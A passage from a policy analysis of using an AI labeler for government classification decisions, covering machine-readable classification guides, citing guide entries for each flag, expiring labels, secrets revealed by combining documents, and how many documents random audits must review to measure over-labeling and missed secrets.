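The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, has gone further. For every classified item, its single guide gives the information's value, the damage disclosure could cause and, where possible, an unclassified way to discuss the subject. This addresses Broyles's complaint that guides leave out the reasons for classification. It could reduce both over-labeling and missed secrets, since a reader who knows why a detail is secret can recognize it in unfamiliar wording and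 ignore harmless mentions of the same subject. The Defense Department calls it a best practice but gives no error rates from before and after the change.

A good guide has no effect if nobody uses it. At one agency with a compliant guide, none of the employees the Information Security Oversight Office interviewed used it or knew it existed. An AI labeler could consult the guide for every document, but only if the guide is in a format it can read. In 2022, only 202 of the Defense Department's 1,810 guides were machine-readable, and the department did not plan to convert the rest as part of the review.

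Developers could require the labeler to cite an entry for every restriction. ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory that works on declassification for the Pentagon, has demonstrated a design that ties each flag to a named exemption. In the demonstration, which used unclassified text, one rule searches for Agent Orange or napalm, and reviewers can point at a highlighted phrase to see which rule flagged it. If a rule is wrong, developers can correct it without replacing the rest of the system.

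The citation makes needless flags easy to reject but does not prevent them. For example, a search for Agent Orange will also find passages from published histories. A strict citation requirement would also leave unflagged any new kind of secret that no guide covers. Sending an official the high-scoring documents that match no guide entry would avoid this and show guide writers where entries are missing.

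### Labels that expire

Expiry dates limit how long a mistake lasts, even if no one finds it. If a labeler needlessly restricts 1,000 documents a year and each label lasts 25 years, the number of needlessly restricted documents will level off at 25,000. With ten-year labels, it will level off at 10,000.

In fiscal year 2011, officials set classification periods of ten years or less in 70 percent of original classification decisions, according to infoDOCKET's *NARA's Information Security Oversight Office Releases 32nd Annual Report to the President* (2012). But a document that draws on several classified sources takes the latest declassification date among them. If 70 percent of sources have short dates, a document that draws on three at random has only about a one-in-three chance of getting a short date. Marking a date for each paragraph would prevent one long-lived detail from keeping the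 whole document secret.

Some secrets are still sensitive when their labels expire. An informant's name may still endanger a family after 30 years, which is why agencies can claim exemptions from the 25-year rule. When a label expires, the labeler could score the document again, open it if the score is low, and refer it to a human reviewer if the score is high. Labels that no person has confirmed could expire sooner, perhaps after a year. But an agency with too few reviewers might extend the labels automatically, which would defeat the purpose of having them expire.

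### Leaks that last and secrets in pieces

Security officials can make a strong case for delaying a release when the agency will soon learn more, such as whether an operation has ended, because a release cannot be undone. Today's estimate of harm leaves out the value of waiting for that information. This argument supports a short restriction with an end date better than a 25-year one. Secrecy can also do permanent harm, for instance if a warning reaches someone a week too late.

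Documents that are harmless on their own can also reveal a secret in combination. A fuel order, a notice cancelling leave and a booking for a harbor pilot may each be trivial, but together they could show when a warship will sail. Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify a collection of unclassified items if the collection reveals something that meets the standard for classification and that no single item reveals.

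The risk of revealing a secret grows faster than the number of open documents. Suppose an office has 15 open documents about a base, and each pair has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing a secret. There are 105 pairs, so the chance that at least one reveals a secret is about 10 percent. With 30 documents there are 435 pairs, and the chance is about 35 percent. The thirtieth document is therefore more dangerous to open than the second, even if its text is no more sensitive. A labeler that scores each document alone will underestimate this danger. Lin's word count accounts for part of it, because a file with many Secret items can need more protection than one with a single Top Secret item. But the count gives unclassified words no weight, so the fuel order would still score zero.

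This argument could be used to restrict any document, since nobody can prove that a document will never be part of a damaging combination. Agencies can limit it by requiring the labeler to name the other documents and the secret they would reveal together. A reviewer could then check the claim and might find that restricting one document is enough. If the pilot booking stays secret, the fuel order and the leave notice may not reveal the date. If the booking is already public, restricting the other two might still protect the date, but restricting the booking would not.

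### How many documents to audit

An agency cannot tell whether any of these remedies has worked without a random audit. Auditors would draw restricted and open documents at random, hide the labels and scores, and ask reviewers to decide afresh. For 95 percent confidence, the number they need is roughly

3.84 × *p*(1 − *p*)/*e*²,

where *p* is the error rate they expect and *e* is the margin of error they will accept.

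| Error rate | Expected rate | Margin | Documents to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless share of restricted documents | 85% | ±5 points | about 200 |
| Harmless share of restricted documents | 85% | ±3 points | about 540 |
| Sensitive share of open documents | 0.11% | ±0.05 points | about 17,500 |

Reading a small sample of the restricted documents is enough to estimate over-labeling. In the set of 10,000 documents, reading 200 of the 1,250 restricted ones would give an estimate of about 1,000 to 1,120 harmless documents restricted. That is between 10 and 11.5 percent of all harmless documents.

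Reading 200 open documents would reveal much less. Only ten of the 8,750 are secret, so reviewers would probably find none. Finding none would be consistent with anything up to about 130 missed secrets, so the labeler could be missing anywhere from almost none of the collection's secrets to 40 percent of them. A margin of a few percentage points is useless when the rate itself is about a tenth of a point. Because this collection has only 8,750 open documents, auditors could get the margin in the last row by reading about 5,800 of them. In a much larger archive, they would need to read the full 17,500. At five minutes each, reading 17,500 documents would take one person about 36 working weeks, compared with two days for 200 restricted documents.

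Reviewers' mistakes also matter more among open documents. If reviewers wrongly call 1 percent of harmless documents sensitive, they will report about 175 false secrets in a sample of 17,500, along with about 20 real ones. Several independent reviewers could reread just those roughly 195 documents at little expense.

Auditors can save time by sampling more heavily among open documents that score just below the threshold, where missed secrets are most likely, and then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. They still need some documents with very low scores, because secrets of a kind the classifier has never learned to recognize will score low. They could also slip 200 known secrets into the labeler's queue, though this tests only the kinds of secrets that people already know about. If the labeler missed 5 percent of the 200, the margin of error would be about three percentage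 points.

Existing government inspections cover nearly enough documents to measure over-labeling. The Information Security Oversight Office examined 161 documents in fiscal year 2024. If they had been a random sample, the office could have estimated the error rate to within about seven percentage points. The office aims to review about 1 percent of an agency's derivatively classified documents, but a fixed percentage is a poor rule. It requires five documents from an agency with 500 and 10,000 from an agency with a million, while about 200 to 400 would give a margin of error of five points at either. The office could produce a usable estimate of overclassification by drawing documents at random, hiding their classification marks from reviewers, and counting needless restriction separately from missing source lists. To estimate missed secrets, it would also have to read unmarked documents.
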